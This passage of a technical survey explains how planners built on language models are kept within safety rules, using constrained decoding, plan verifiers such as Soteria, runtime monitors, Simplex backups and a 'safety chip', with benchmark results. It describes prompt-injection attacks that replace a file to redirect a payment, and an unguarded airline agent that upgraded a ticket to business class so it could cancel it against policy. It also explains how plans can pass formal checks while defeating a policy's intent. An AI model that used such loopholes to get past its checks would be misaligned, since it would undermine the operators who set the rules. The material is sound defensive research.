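|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Banking tasks | About twice as many | 18 of 48 runs |
| TypeGuard, a similar system in Haskell | Workplace chat tasks | 15 of 21 tasks | 8 of 21 tasks |
| Typed Scala, DeepSeek V3.2 | Retail customer service | 74.6% | 75.5% |
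| Typed Scala, MiniMax M2.5 | Fixing software bugs | 43.3% | 41.7% |

The first two rows come from Garby and colleagues and the last two from Odersky and colleagues. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 tasks without attacks, and it completed 49. In 22 of the other 48, the plan ran but didn't do what the user wanted. The policies caused most of the remaining 26 failures.

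The Scala results look much better, but they mainly show that writing typed programs doesn't make a model worse at its job. The compiler's error messages may even help. The losses in the first two rows occur because some useful tasks require what the policy forbids. For example, a user may ask the agent to pay a bill whose amount is in a file that the policy marks as untrusted.

Garby and colleagues let the plan mark a particular value as trusted, in an explicit instruction that an auditor can find later. With this option, their agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its policies on, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. Without the option, the agent resisted this attack but could not do the same task when the file was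 genuine.

None of this enforces the hygiene rule. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time and cannot naturally express a requirement about the whole run. Enforcing a rule about order requires a limit that takes earlier calls into account.

### Removing choices while the planner writes

A language model writes a plan by giving each possible continuation a probability and then picking one. In constrained decoding, a program sets the probability of forbidden continuations to zero before the model picks. The robot planner in *SELP*, by Wu, Xiong and colleagues, takes its constraints from a formula in temporal logic.

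First, the planner translates the user's instructions into a formula. A program then converts the formula into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads the plan one action at a time. Its current state records what matters about the earlier actions for satisfying the formula. In some states, called accepting states, the plan so far satisfies the formula. When the model proposes an action, the program looks up the state that action would lead to. If no accepting state is reachable from there, the program sets the action's probability to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1, and the model chooses again.

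The hygiene rule needs an automaton with just two working states, CLEAN and SUSPECT. PICK-CLEANER moves it to SUSPECT, where SERVE-MEAL is unavailable until a successful WASH-GRIPPER moves it back. (Strictly, there is a third state for a broken rule, which the robot can never enter.) Suppose the robot has put the cleaner on its trolley and is now standing at the sink with a tray of food in reach. The model's probabilities might change like this:

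| Next skill | Model's probability | After removing SERVE-MEAL |
|---|---|---|
| SERVE-MEAL | 0.75 | 0 |
| GO | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| WASH-GRIPPER | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The robot can't serve the meal now, whatever the model's probabilities are, so the home would not have to repeat 30,000 trials to support this one rule after an upgrade. But the home must update the automaton with the actual result of the wash. If the planner writes the whole plan before the robot moves, as SELP does, the automaton has to assume that the wash will work.

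Wu and colleagues tested SELP on two kinds of simulated task, with 500 tasks of each kind and up to five constraints per task. In one, a drone had to visit rooms in a building, for example going to the orange room before the black one. In the other, a robot arm had to move coloured blocks from racks into boxes. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which they had trained further on examples of efficient plans.

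| Planner | Drone: finished and kept the rules | Drone: finished at all | Arm: finished and kept the rules | Arm: finished at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 37.6% | 78.2% | 30.8% | 66.0% |
| Search through the automaton | 84.6% | 84.6% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| SELP without constrained decoding | 80.8% | 95.4% | 69.6% | 88.4% |
| SELP without training | 77.8% | 84.6% | 81.4% | 87.0% |
| SELP | 95.2% | 100% | 93.6% | 99.4% |

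Constrained decoding raised the trained model's share of fully successful plans by 14 percentage points for the drone and 24 for the arm. The exhaustive search never broke a rule but often reached its five-minute limit before finishing. The drone automata averaged 354 states and over 21,000 transitions, so these tasks were far more complicated than the hygiene rule. GPT-4 is an old model, so its scores are weak evidence of how often a current one would break the rules without help.

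SELP removes every action that would break the formula, but it can still fail because an automaton built from the wrong formula enforces the wrong rule. The translation into a formula was correct for 98.0% of the drone tasks and 95.2% of the arm tasks.

### Dead ends

A limit can leave the planner with only choices that follow the rules but cannot complete the task. SELP avoids some of these dead ends by looking ahead in the automaton. In one of its drone tasks, the drone has to visit the blue room and the black room but may never enter the black room after the blue one. Going to the blue room first breaks no rule at that moment but makes the task impossible. SELP therefore removes the blue room from the choices until the drone has been to the black room.

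This look-ahead covers only the formula. Suppose the carer wants lunch served, the robot has just handled the cleaner, and the sink is out of order. The automaton still has a path to success, through WASH-GRIPPER and then SERVE-MEAL, but the robot can't take it. The robot can keep driving between rooms until its battery runs out without breaking the hygiene rule. To detect this in advance, the program would have to search the automaton together with a model of the building, including the state of the sink. It would then be a computed planner again, with the same need for a complete model and the same explosion in the number of states.

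The robot can also get stuck even when an allowed action would let it continue. In the table of probabilities above, removing SERVE-MEAL leaves GO four times as likely as WASH-GRIPPER, just as before. The model will probably send the robot away from the sink, because the limit changes which skills it can choose but gives it no information about why or what to do instead. SELP's results fit this explanation. Without training on good plans, the constrained model left 15.4% of drone tasks and 13% of arm tasks unfinished. With training, it finished nearly all of them. Runs that exceeded the time limit counted as failures, so a planner that kept wandering or proposing forbidden actions would raise the share of unfinished tasks.

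An explanation can help the planner recover. In the Scala system, the compiler rejected between 0.3% and 8% of the programs in the customer-service tests, and the agents usually fixed the problem within one or two attempts after reading the error message. For a robot, engineers can also add a skill such as CALL-STAFF that is available in every state, and make the robot use it after a fixed number of steps without progress. Staff will then know about a problem such as a broken sink, although the residents' lunch may still be late.

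### Tight limits and general-purpose planners

Limits don't always reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025) had engineers write down the preconditions and effects of each robot skill. A language model proposes the next action, and a program checks its preconditions. If one isn't met, for example because a cupboard door is closed, the program tries to insert steps that would satisfy it. On a benchmark of simulated household tasks, this method raised the success rate by an average of 40 percentage points across several language models. The check removes only actions that would have failed anyway.

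The full system also runs a symbolic planner, which searches at every step for a complete solution that needs no further help from the language model. On the 134 household tasks, its rate of finding one was 97% with GPT-4o-mini and 94% with GPT-4o. Byrd and colleagues then wrote 16 harder tasks, such as cooking an egg without a skill for cooking, and the rates fell to 0.4% and 1.6%. With GPT-4o, the full system still completed 15 of the 16, because the language model could infer, for example, that a pan on a lit stove cooks an egg. The engineers had not described that effect, so a planner limited to their description could not have used it.

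They also gave ten tasks to a real four-legged robot with an arm. The combined system completed all ten, the language model alone completed five, and the symbolic planner alone completed three. In one task, the robot had to get a bag from a person who would hand it over only in exchange for a drink. A list of permitted sequences written in advance would probably not have included this exchange. Ten tasks are too few for precise percentages, but they show that limiting a home robot to routines its engineers had foreseen would prevent it from completing some tasks it could otherwise do.

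How much a limit reduces the robot's usefulness therefore depends on how many legitimate requests need the skill it removes. Disabling SERVE-MEAL while the gripper is suspect interferes very little, because every proper lunch can include a wash. The home can also enforce this limit on any planner. Removing OPEN-DOOR interferes far more, because deliveries and the daughter's request both need it. An automaton could keep OPEN-DOOR in the library and disable it until the robot has confirmed who is asking, but the guarantee would then depend on that confirmation.

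## Checking each plan before it runs

The home can also let the language model write any plan and have a separate program check it before the robot moves. The model then needs no certificate and only has to write in a language the program can read, such as a list of skill calls. For the hygiene rule, the checker tracks whether the gripper is suspect as it goes through the list, and rejects the plan if a meal starts while the gripper is suspect. This checker takes a dozen lines of code, which a second engineer can read in a few minutes. It needs only the finished plan, so it works with any model, whereas constrained decoding needs access to the model's probabilities.

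### Why checking is easier than planning

With four skills there are about 1.1 trillion possible plans of 20 calls. A planner has to find a good one among them, but a checker only has to read the 20 calls it is given. Real planners search much more efficiently than a blind search, but planning is still hard in the worst case. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) gives the standard result that deciding whether a classical planning problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and most computer scientists believe that no method solves them quickly in every case.

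Part of the proof in *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (2011) helps explain why checking a plan is easier than finding one. An imaginary machine that always guesses right could pick one action, check that it is allowed, update the state and forget the previous one. When actions are described as in STRIPS, each check is quick, so the hard part is guessing the actions. If a language model supplies the guesses, only the quick checks remain. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* proves that a program can check a given sequence of states and actions in polynomial time, even when logical rules describe the actions.

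Checking a plan takes time polynomial in its length, but for a few problems even the shortest plan is enormous. With 30 true-or-false facts, it can have up to about a billion steps. Household plans are short, so length is rarely a problem, but other features of a plan also make it harder to check.

A plan with 20 independent yes-or-no branches has about a million paths, and the checker has to cover all of them. For the hygiene rule, it can record at each point in the plan whether the gripper could be clean and whether it could be suspect, and merge the paths that agree. The work then grows with the length of the program instead of the number of paths. But merging paths can make the checker reject good plans. Suppose the robot fetches the cleaner only if the trolley is empty, and later washes its gripper only if the trolley was empty. After merging, the checker no longer has a record that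 the two branches depend on the same condition, so it has to allow for the impossible case where the robot fetches the cleaner but skips the wash. Keeping track of such links takes a more powerful solver and, in the worst case, exponential time.

Checking a program with loops can be as hard as planning, because a loop of a few lines can step through every combination of n facts, as a counter does.

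Uncertain outcomes also make a plan hard to check. If each of 20 actions can turn out in two ways, there are again about a million histories, and the checker has to add up the probabilities of the successful ones. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk prove in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* that deciding whether a fixed sequence of actions reaches its goal with at least a required probability is complete for PP, a class of counting-like problems. Nobody knows a fast exact method for these problems, but engineers can estimate the probability to within two percentage points, at 95% confidence, from about 2,400 simulated runs. Sometimes even the effects of an action are hard to work out. In *Message-Based Web Service Composition, Integrity Constraints, and Planning under Uncertainty* (2014), general rules about the world determine each action's side effects. Checking even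 a plain sequence is then harder than the hardest problems in NP, unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are the same.

### From a robot program to a finite model

The verdicts that *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* used for training can also decide which programs a robot runs. The method checks a program in four steps:

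1. A parser turns the program into a syntax tree, which records how its statements fit together.
2. Fixed rules turn the tree into a finite-state machine. A call such as "drive" becomes a state labelled with that action, and an "if" becomes two transitions, one for each answer from a sensor.
3. A second model describes the surroundings. It has one state for every combination of sensor facts, and it can move from any of them to any other.
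4. A model checker searches the two models together for a run that breaks the rule.

In one test, an outdoor robot had to turn right at an intersection without sending a drive command at the step after it saw a pedestrian. GPT-4o-mini wrote two programs from the same request. The model checker rejected one and returned a counterexample in which the robot sees a pedestrian and stops, a second pedestrian arrives, and the robot sends the drive command without looking again. The other program passed, and the robot made the turn safely.

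A program for the indoor robot failed in a similar way. The robot may ask for help with a backpack only when a person and the backpack are both present. In the counterexample, someone answers "no" and takes the backpack away, and the robot then asks the next person to load the missing backpack. The model checker finds this case because its model lets the backpack disappear at any step, whereas a tester would have to think of it.

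This very permissive model of the surroundings makes a pass strong evidence, since it covers pedestrians who appear at the worst possible moment. It can also cause false alarms, because the checker may reject a program over a sequence of events that could never happen. The model also doubles in size with every extra sensor fact. The method counts each function call as one time step, so the pedestrian rule concerns what the robot does after its sensor reports someone. If a drive command lasts two seconds and a child runs out after one, the robot can hit the child even though the program satisfies the rule. The guarantee also assumes that the pedestrian detector works.

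### A cancellation plan that fails

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks plans for software agents, whose mistakes can also be hard to undo. It has the language model write each plan as a guarded transition system, a graph in which each state is a stage of the procedure and each transition makes at most one tool call. Each transition has a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that must be true before the plan can take that transition.

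One of their examples is an airline agent that receives the request "Cancel reservation RES123". Two of the airline's rules apply. The agent must first confirm that the customer has not flown any part of the trip, and the booking must be no more than 24 hours old. The language model proposes this plan:

| State | Tool call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | Fetch the reservation | CHECK_AGE |
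| CHECK_AGE | Compute *hrs*, the hours since booking | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | None | DO_CANCEL if *hrs* ≤ 24, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | Cancel the reservation | DONE |

Each tool has a contract with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its result. Soteria goes through the graph and computes Σ(s), a formula for everything known about the plan's data when execution reaches state s. A tool call adds its postcondition to Σ, and a branch adds its guard. Dafny, an existing program verifier, then tries to prove three things.

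**Preconditions.** For a call to tool a under guard g, the inputs must satisfy the tool's precondition Pₐ in every case that the plan allows:

Σ(s) ∧ g → Pₐ.

**Progress.** Every state must be reachable, and the plan must never get stuck. If the guards leaving a state are g₁ to gₙ, at least one of them has to be true:

Σ(s) → (g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ).

The cancellation plan passes this check because *hrs* is either at most 24 or more than 24. If the model had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", the plan would get stuck on a booking exactly 24 hours old.

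**Policy.** Soteria keeps an imaginary log of the calls that each path would make, with their order, inputs and results. The flown-status rule requires every cancellation in the log to follow a flown-status check on the same reservation that returned "nothing flown". On the path to DONE, the log contains one cancellation and no flown-status check, so Dafny can't prove that the plan follows the rule, and Soteria rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool.

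The corrected plan needs a new state, CHECK_FLOWN, and must refuse the cancellation if the customer has used any of the flights. Adding the flown-status call but ignoring its answer would not be enough, because the log could then contain a cancellation after the result "already flown".

The policy check also traces where data came from. For example, a refund amount must come from a reservation lookup, so the agent can't invent one. However, Soteria's plan checker labels a value only with the tool that produced it, not the specific call. A plan that looks up reservations A and B, then refunds A with the amount paid for B, would pass the refund formula as He and colleagues encode it. The formula requires a lookup of A and an amount from some lookup, but it doesn't require the amount to come from the lookup of A.

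### Sub-plans, repairs and a monitor

Airline procedures recur, so Soteria keeps a library of sub-plans for jobs such as cancelling and refunding. It verifies each sub-plan once. A larger plan can then call the sub-plan like a tool, and the checker looks only at the sub-plan's contract. In a test on 50 airline tasks, sub-plans reduced the median plan from 11 states to 8. With them, 65 of 68 plans passed all checks within the allowed attempts, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

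However, contracts can omit the history that made the composition theorem fail. A checker that reads only the contracts of "fetch the cleaner" and "serve lunch" would not detect a missing wash unless those contracts mention the state of the gripper.

When a plan fails, the language model receives the error and tries again, up to eight times. In the cancellation example, the error identifies the flown-status rule. If no attempt passes every check, Soteria uses the plan that passed the most and adds warnings about the rules it could not prove. The agent may therefore start work with a plan that the checker did not fully accept.

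In Soteria's usual mode, the language-model agent carrying out the task sees a fully accepted plan as a list of remaining steps, but it can still call other tools. Soteria therefore checks every proposed call again, using a runtime monitor that adds the call to the real log and blocks it if it would break a rule. After a call is blocked, the agent can use the plan to find another way to continue. If a tool returns a result that violates its postcondition, Soteria stops, because the proof relied on that postcondition.

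There is also a strict mode that accepts only fully verified plans and blocks every call the plan does not allow at that point. If a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, strict mode blocks the harmless lookup unless the plan included it.

### Results with and without the monitor

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a retailer and 43 involving files, documents and the command line. They compared it with an agent without guardrails and with three systems that check each call as the agent makes it, one of which uses a language model as the judge. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it and broke no rule. The table gives the best result among the four alternatives, followed by Soteria's.

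| Model | Airline | Retail | Files and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50% → 60% | 20% → 35% | 2% → 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36% → 62% | 39% → 46% | 2% → 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% → 70% | 32% → 56% | 5% → 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% → 88% | 46% → 90% | 12% → 19% |

The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. Soteria followed every rule in every task, while no alternative did so in more than 93% of the tasks in any test.

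The perfect score follows largely from the design, because the monitor enforces the same formulas that the researchers use to count violations. A lower score would have pointed to a bug. The researchers also corrected some formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. The success rates are more informative, because a system could follow every rule by doing nothing.

The largest gain, for Claude Opus 4.6 on the retail tasks, was mainly in usefulness. Without guardrails, the model often gathered all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. With a plan that specified which change to make and when, it made the expected change in all of them.

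Some agents completed more of the file tasks without Soteria than with it. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30% of them without guardrails, but most of those runs broke a rule, such as the one requiring agents to read a file back after writing it. How much Soteria helps on these tasks depends on how much the reader cares about such rules.

An experiment on the airline tasks added the parts of Soteria one at a time:

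| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: kept all rules | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: kept all rules | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without checking | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| Plan checking added | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| Sub-plans added | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| Monitor added | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

Plan checking alone made little difference, probably because the agent could depart from the plan it had verified. The monitor produced most of the improvement. However, the experiment didn't test the monitor with unchecked plans, so it can't show how much plan checking adds to monitoring.

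The gain in success was smaller in repeated trials. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, with only three attempts allowed at each plan, Soteria succeeded 50.8% of the time and AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor without a plan, 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. AgentSpec broke about four rules per run, while Soteria broke none. Soteria cost more in conversations because it writes a new plan every time the customer speaks. An airline task with GPT-5.4-mini cost 12.5 cents, compared with 3.1 cents without guardrails.

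### Checking whole plans and unfinished ones

*SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) divides hard tasks differently. It estimates a task's difficulty from the language model's confidence in its own output. If confidence is low, it splits the goal into sub-goals and plans for each in turn. If a sub-goal fails three times, it revises an earlier sub-plan, which may have left the robot in a bad position. Finally, it checks the whole plan. That check takes more work than reading contracts, but it would catch a meal served after the cleaner even if every sub-plan were harmless alone.

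SafePilot uses one solver for conditions on a single step, such as "the block must be clear", and another for temporal logic. A human expert approves the formulas. In one of its examples, a driver starts in city A, has to reach F and G, and must visit C and D before G. GPT-4o first proposed A, B, C, B, F, G, which misses D. The checker returned the plan along with the rule it had broken, and the model produced

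A, B, C, B, A, E, D, E, A, B, F, G.

The plan passed even though it takes 11 moves and going to D first would take only 9, because the checker tests whether a plan is valid, not whether it is short. The approved formula also uses "until" where it should use "weak until", as the hygiene rule did, so it would require the driver to visit C and D even on a trip that never goes to G. The mistake does no harm here because the goal includes G.

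Xu and colleagues tested SafePilot on 50 block-stacking problems with 5 to 13 blocks and 50 navigation problems with 7 to 15 cities. It found more valid plans than versions that didn't divide the task into sub-goals, didn't explain errors or allowed only one attempt. The advantage was greatest on the harder block problems, but even SafePilot solved fewer of them as the number of blocks grew. After 20 failed attempts at a plan, it reports failure rather than running an unchecked plan, which leaves some tasks unfinished.

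*SafeInferCom* checks plans while the model is still reasoning. Reasoning models often write words such as "wait" or "alternatively" before they change direction. At these points, the system pauses the model and has a copy of it write down the plan so far, which a validator then checks. If the plan is valid and reaches the goal, the system stops the model and returns the plan. If the plan breaks no rule but is unfinished, the model continues. If the plan contains an error, the model receives a description of it, and after three checks in a row with the same kind of error, the model has to rethink its approach.

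Stopping early helps because models sometimes find a correct plan and then abandon it. The 32-billion-parameter model had already found a valid plan in 84% of its failures in Miconic, a set of problems about lifts. After producing an unsafe plan, the models revised what they had already written less than 37% of the time on average.

The researchers tested three sizes of a DeepSeek-R1 model on 500 problems from five planning areas:

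| Method | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 10.4% | 54.8% | 82.8% |
| Up to three attempts with feedback | 13.6% | 83.2% | 92.6% |
| SafeInferCom | 14.2% | 78.2% | 93.2% |
| SafeInferCom with up to three attempts | 19.6% | 90.8% | 98.4% |

For the 14B model, checking complete plans worked better than checking unfinished ones, and doing both worked best for all three models. With the 32B model, doing both was also faster on average than a single attempt, at 116 seconds compared with 132. The copy sometimes misreports the plan so far; its version matched a human reading in 87.5% of 128 cases. These errors can waste time or misdirect the correction, but they can't make an invalid plan pass, because the system returns the same text that the validator checked.

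Fast Downward, a search-based planner, solved all 500 problems. To test whether every action in a plan is possible, a checker needs a description of what each action does. A search-based planner can use the same description to find a plan itself, so the home could handle such problems without the language model. The language model is more useful when the request is in ordinary words, when search takes too long, or when a checker exists but no suitable planner does. *SafeInferCom* gives VirtualHome, a simulator of household tasks, as an example of the last case. In VirtualHome, the paper's method raised the 14B model's success rate from 20% to 59%, and to 69% with repeated attempts.

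### Plans that are valid but physically impossible

A symbolic checker can accept a plan that a robot can't physically carry out. *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that has to get two primary-coloured objects onto a rack. A red one is already there, and a blue one is out of reach. The plan is to pick up a hook, use it to pull the blue object closer, then pick up the object and place it on the rack. The order makes sense, but if the robot grips the hook in the wrong place, it can't pull the object close enough to pick it up. The checker can't detect this problem because facts such as "holding the hook" don't include the position of the grip.

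Text2Motion chooses the physical details of all the steps together. Each skill has a learned function Q that estimates its chance of success from a state s with settings a, such as where to grip or how far to pull. A learned model predicts the state after each step. The planner looks for settings that maximise

Q₁(s₁, a₁) × Q₂(s₂, a₂) × … × Q_H(s_H, a_H),

where H is the number of skills in the plan. A grip that is excellent for lifting the hook but useless for pulling gives a low product. On a set of tabletop tasks, this method succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 13% for earlier language-based planners. SayCan, for example, considers only the next skill, so it may have picked up the hook badly before it considers the pull.

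The product resembles the bound that Neary and colleagues calculate from certificates, but each Q is only an estimate. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, therefore treats the problem as estimating and maximising the chance that a sequence succeeds. A home could use such an estimate to filter out plans that are very unlikely to succeed, after a symbolic checker has enforced the hygiene rule. A high estimate should not override the checker, because a plan to serve lunch with a suspect gripper can still be very likely to succeed physically.

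### What an accepted plan guarantees

If the checker accepts a plan, then every run that its model allows satisfies the rules it checked. The language model can be unreliable, or even hostile, without affecting this conclusion. But errors elsewhere can still let a bad plan through:

| Part that the home has to trust | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| The checker | A bug makes it skip the last call |
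| The translation of the plan into a model | It leaves out a branch |
| The skill descriptions | They promise a clean gripper after every wash |
| The rules | Nobody has written one about sleeping residents |
| The starting state | The record shows a clean gripper, but it is suspect |
| The program that runs the plan | It skips the wash |

The skill descriptions need care, because a certificate with p = 0.98 allows two failed washes in a hundred. If the description lists only the successful outcome, the checker will accept a plan that goes straight from WASH-GRIPPER to SERVE-MEAL. Listing the failure too makes the checker reject that plan unless it adds a branch that tries again or calls staff. Soteria's checker treats every call as meeting its postcondition, so the runtime check has to stop the agent when one doesn't.

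In a long conversation, it is easy to check a plan from the wrong starting state. As He and colleagues describe it, Soteria's plan checker begins with an empty log, and the system writes a new plan at each turn. At worst, this makes the new plan repeat a check under the flown-status rule. It would be dangerous for the hygiene rule, because a plan to serve lunch would pass if the checker's log omitted that the robot had handled the cleaner in the previous turn. Soteria's monitor keeps the real log, so it could still block the meal.

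A plan can also provably satisfy the formal rules and still defeat the purpose of a policy. In one airline run without guardrails, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one of them to business class and then cancelled it, because the airline lets customers cancel business tickets. This is a workaround that, according to He and colleagues, the policy doesn't permit. But their cancellation formula requires only one of several grounds, such as an earlier lookup that shows a business cabin. An agent that confirmed the flown status, bought the upgrade, looked up the reservation again and cancelled it would satisfy the cancellation formulas. Preventing this requires a separate rule about upgrades. Similarly, a checker would accept the stranger's request at the care home unless a rule covers who may ask for a resident.

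### Tasks that resist planning in advance

Some requests depend on information that the robot will get only while carrying them out. If a resident has lost her hearing aid, the robot can plan to search five rooms, with a branch for finding it in each. But it may find the aid under a sleeping cat, or meet a nurse who remembers seeing it in the laundry. Nobody can write a branch for every such possibility, and the checker can check only the branches in the plan.

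Soteria also rejects plans with loops that return to an earlier state, so "serve lunch until the cart is empty" needs a fixed list of trays or a maximum number of rounds. Plans can leave some decisions to a language model, such as picking a suitable flight, as long as a program can check the answer against a condition, such as every flight having enough seats. The model still decides anything the condition doesn't cover, such as whether the customer would want to leave at five in the morning. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, far fewer than a long software task takes.

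A common way around these limits is to plan in stages. The robot checks and runs a short plan, looks at the result and then makes the next one. But Xu and colleagues point out that a series of verified steps can leave a robot unable to reach its goal, as in the dead end with a suspect gripper and a broken sink.

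## Blocking unsafe steps during execution

A plan can pass every check and still become dangerous while the robot carries it out. The wash may fail, or a resident may step into the corridor after the robot has set off. A planner that chooses the next step after each result, as Gemini Robotics ER 2 does, may never produce a complete plan to check.

A runtime monitor inspects each step just before it happens and can block it. Dantas and colleagues found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents. But its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences of steps, because a monitor can't check actions the model hasn't generated yet.

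### A monitor with a backup

Control engineers had a similar problem long before language models, because their best controllers were often too complicated to verify. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed an architecture called Simplex, which lets such a controller run under supervision. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe its three parts:

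- An advanced controller does the work. It performs well but has no certificate.
- A baseline controller, which engineers have verified, takes over when necessary and keeps the system safe.
- A decision module, also verified, watches the state of the system and switches between the two controllers.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) argues that such techniques matter more as controllers come to rely on machine learning.

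Aviation engineers call the general pattern run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the uncertified controller was a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a tight turn, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision system, then less than two years in service, rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

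Robotics has similar systems. The Robotarium, a laboratory that people use over the internet, runs visitors' code on its small robots. Its staff can't verify every submission, so a filter adjusts the robots' commands whenever they would lead to a collision.

The pattern suits a language-model planner because the proof covers only the monitor and the backup, so the home could replace the model without redoing the proof. But Hobbs and colleagues point out that run-time assurance adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for hackers. They advise against it where a simple controller would do the job, and they don't regard it as a substitute for having some confidence in the main controller.

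### Intervening while recovery is still possible

Let A be the set of admissible states, meaning those that break no safety rule at that moment. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour is in A, because it has not hit anything yet. The monitor therefore needs a smaller set, R, of recoverable states. From any state in R, the backup can keep the system in R, and therefore in A, for good. The planner may take a step only if

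every state that the step could lead to is in R.

Otherwise the backup takes over. If the robot starts in R, it never leaves R, whatever the planner proposes. When the monitor allows a step, the condition ensures that the robot is still in R afterwards. When the monitor blocks a step, the backup acts from a state in R and keeps the robot there. Either way, the robot is in R at the next check, and the same argument applies again.

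Suppose the care-home robot is driving towards a closed glass door at its top speed of 2 metres per second. The backup is to brake, which reduces the speed by 1 metre per second every second. With v for the speed and b for the braking rate, the robot needs

v² / 2b = 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres

to stop. The monitor checks every half second, during which the robot covers 1 metre. One possible monitor checks only whether the robot would hit the door before the next check. Another uses the recovery condition, so it requires at least 2 metres to remain after the step.

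| Distance to the door | Distance after another half second | Next-step monitor | Recovery monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m | 3.5 m | Continue | Continue |
| 3.5 m | 2.5 m | Continue | Continue |
| 2.5 m | 1.5 m | Continue | Brake, stopping 0.5 m from the door |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m | Continue | – |
| 0.5 m | Collision | Brake, too late | – |

The next-step monitor applies the brakes when the robot is half a metre from the glass door, and the robot hits the door at about 1.7 metres per second. Each of the monitor's earlier checks was correct, because the robot was not going to touch the door within the next half second.

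Because the condition covers every possible next state, it can make a robot very cautious. A wet floor would halve the braking rate and double the stopping distance to 4 metres, so if the floor might be wet, the monitor has to brake at 4.5 metres. If the floor is actually dry, the robot will stop 2.5 metres from the door for no visible reason.

Looking one step ahead is enough when the robot can keep a rule by doing nothing. As long as the robot has not broken the hygiene rule, it can avoid breaking it by never serving another meal, so for this rule every state in A is also in R. The monitor only has to block SERVE-MEAL while the gripper is suspect. Deadlines require looking further ahead. If a resident must eat by noon and serving lunch takes twenty minutes, a monitor that first intervenes at 11:59 is too late.

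Engineers can compute R in advance, which makes each check fast, but for complicated systems the calculation may be impractical or may produce a set much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, they can simulate the backup during the run and check that it reaches a state already known to be safe, such as standing still. The F-16 system simulates its recovery in this way. Simulation takes computing time at every check, and its predictions become less reliable as the manoeuvre gets longer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the current methods as different compromises between computing time and excessive caution.

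The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the planner. If it returned control when the robot was barely inside R, control could keep switching between the planner and the backup. Mehmood and colleagues require a wider safety margin for switching back to the planner than for switching to the backup. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead keeps the backup in control until it has stabilised the system.

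Finally, the monitor and the backup must run correctly in every control cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) emphasises. If they share a computer with the planner and that computer crashes, nothing will apply the brakes.

### The safety chip

For rules about the order of skills, a monitor can use the same kind of automaton as constrained decoding, but without access to the model's probabilities. Yang, Raman and colleagues, in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built such a monitor at Brown University for a language model that chooses one action at a time. It works as follows:

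1. A person writes the rules in English. A language model translates them into temporal logic, and an expert checks the formulas.
2. A program combines the formulas into one automaton.
3. When the planner proposes an action, the chip works out which propositions the action would change and follows the matching transition. If the new state has no path to an accepting state, the chip blocks the action.
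4. A language model receives the rules, the blocked action and the changes it would have caused. It writes an explanation, which the chip adds to the planner's prompt.

Suppose the planner proposes SERVE-MEAL while the gripper is suspect. The chip blocks the call, and the explanation might be that the robot has handled the cleaner and must wash its gripper before serving. Without an explanation, the planner would probably keep proposing similar actions, because its prompt would not have changed. A bad explanation can waste time but can't allow a forbidden action, because the automaton alone determines what to block.

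Yang and colleagues tested the chip with GPT-4 on 20 simulated household tasks, with one to five rules per task. The rules in one experiment covered only the order in which the robot entered rooms, while those in the other also covered objects. A run counted as successful if it reached the goal, even if it broke a rule on the way.

| Planner | Rooms: kept the rules | Rooms: successful | Objects: kept the rules | Objects: successful |
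|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
| Rules in the prompt, in experts' wording | 54% | 100% | 62% | 96% |
| Chip with unchecked formulas | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Chip with expert-checked formulas | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

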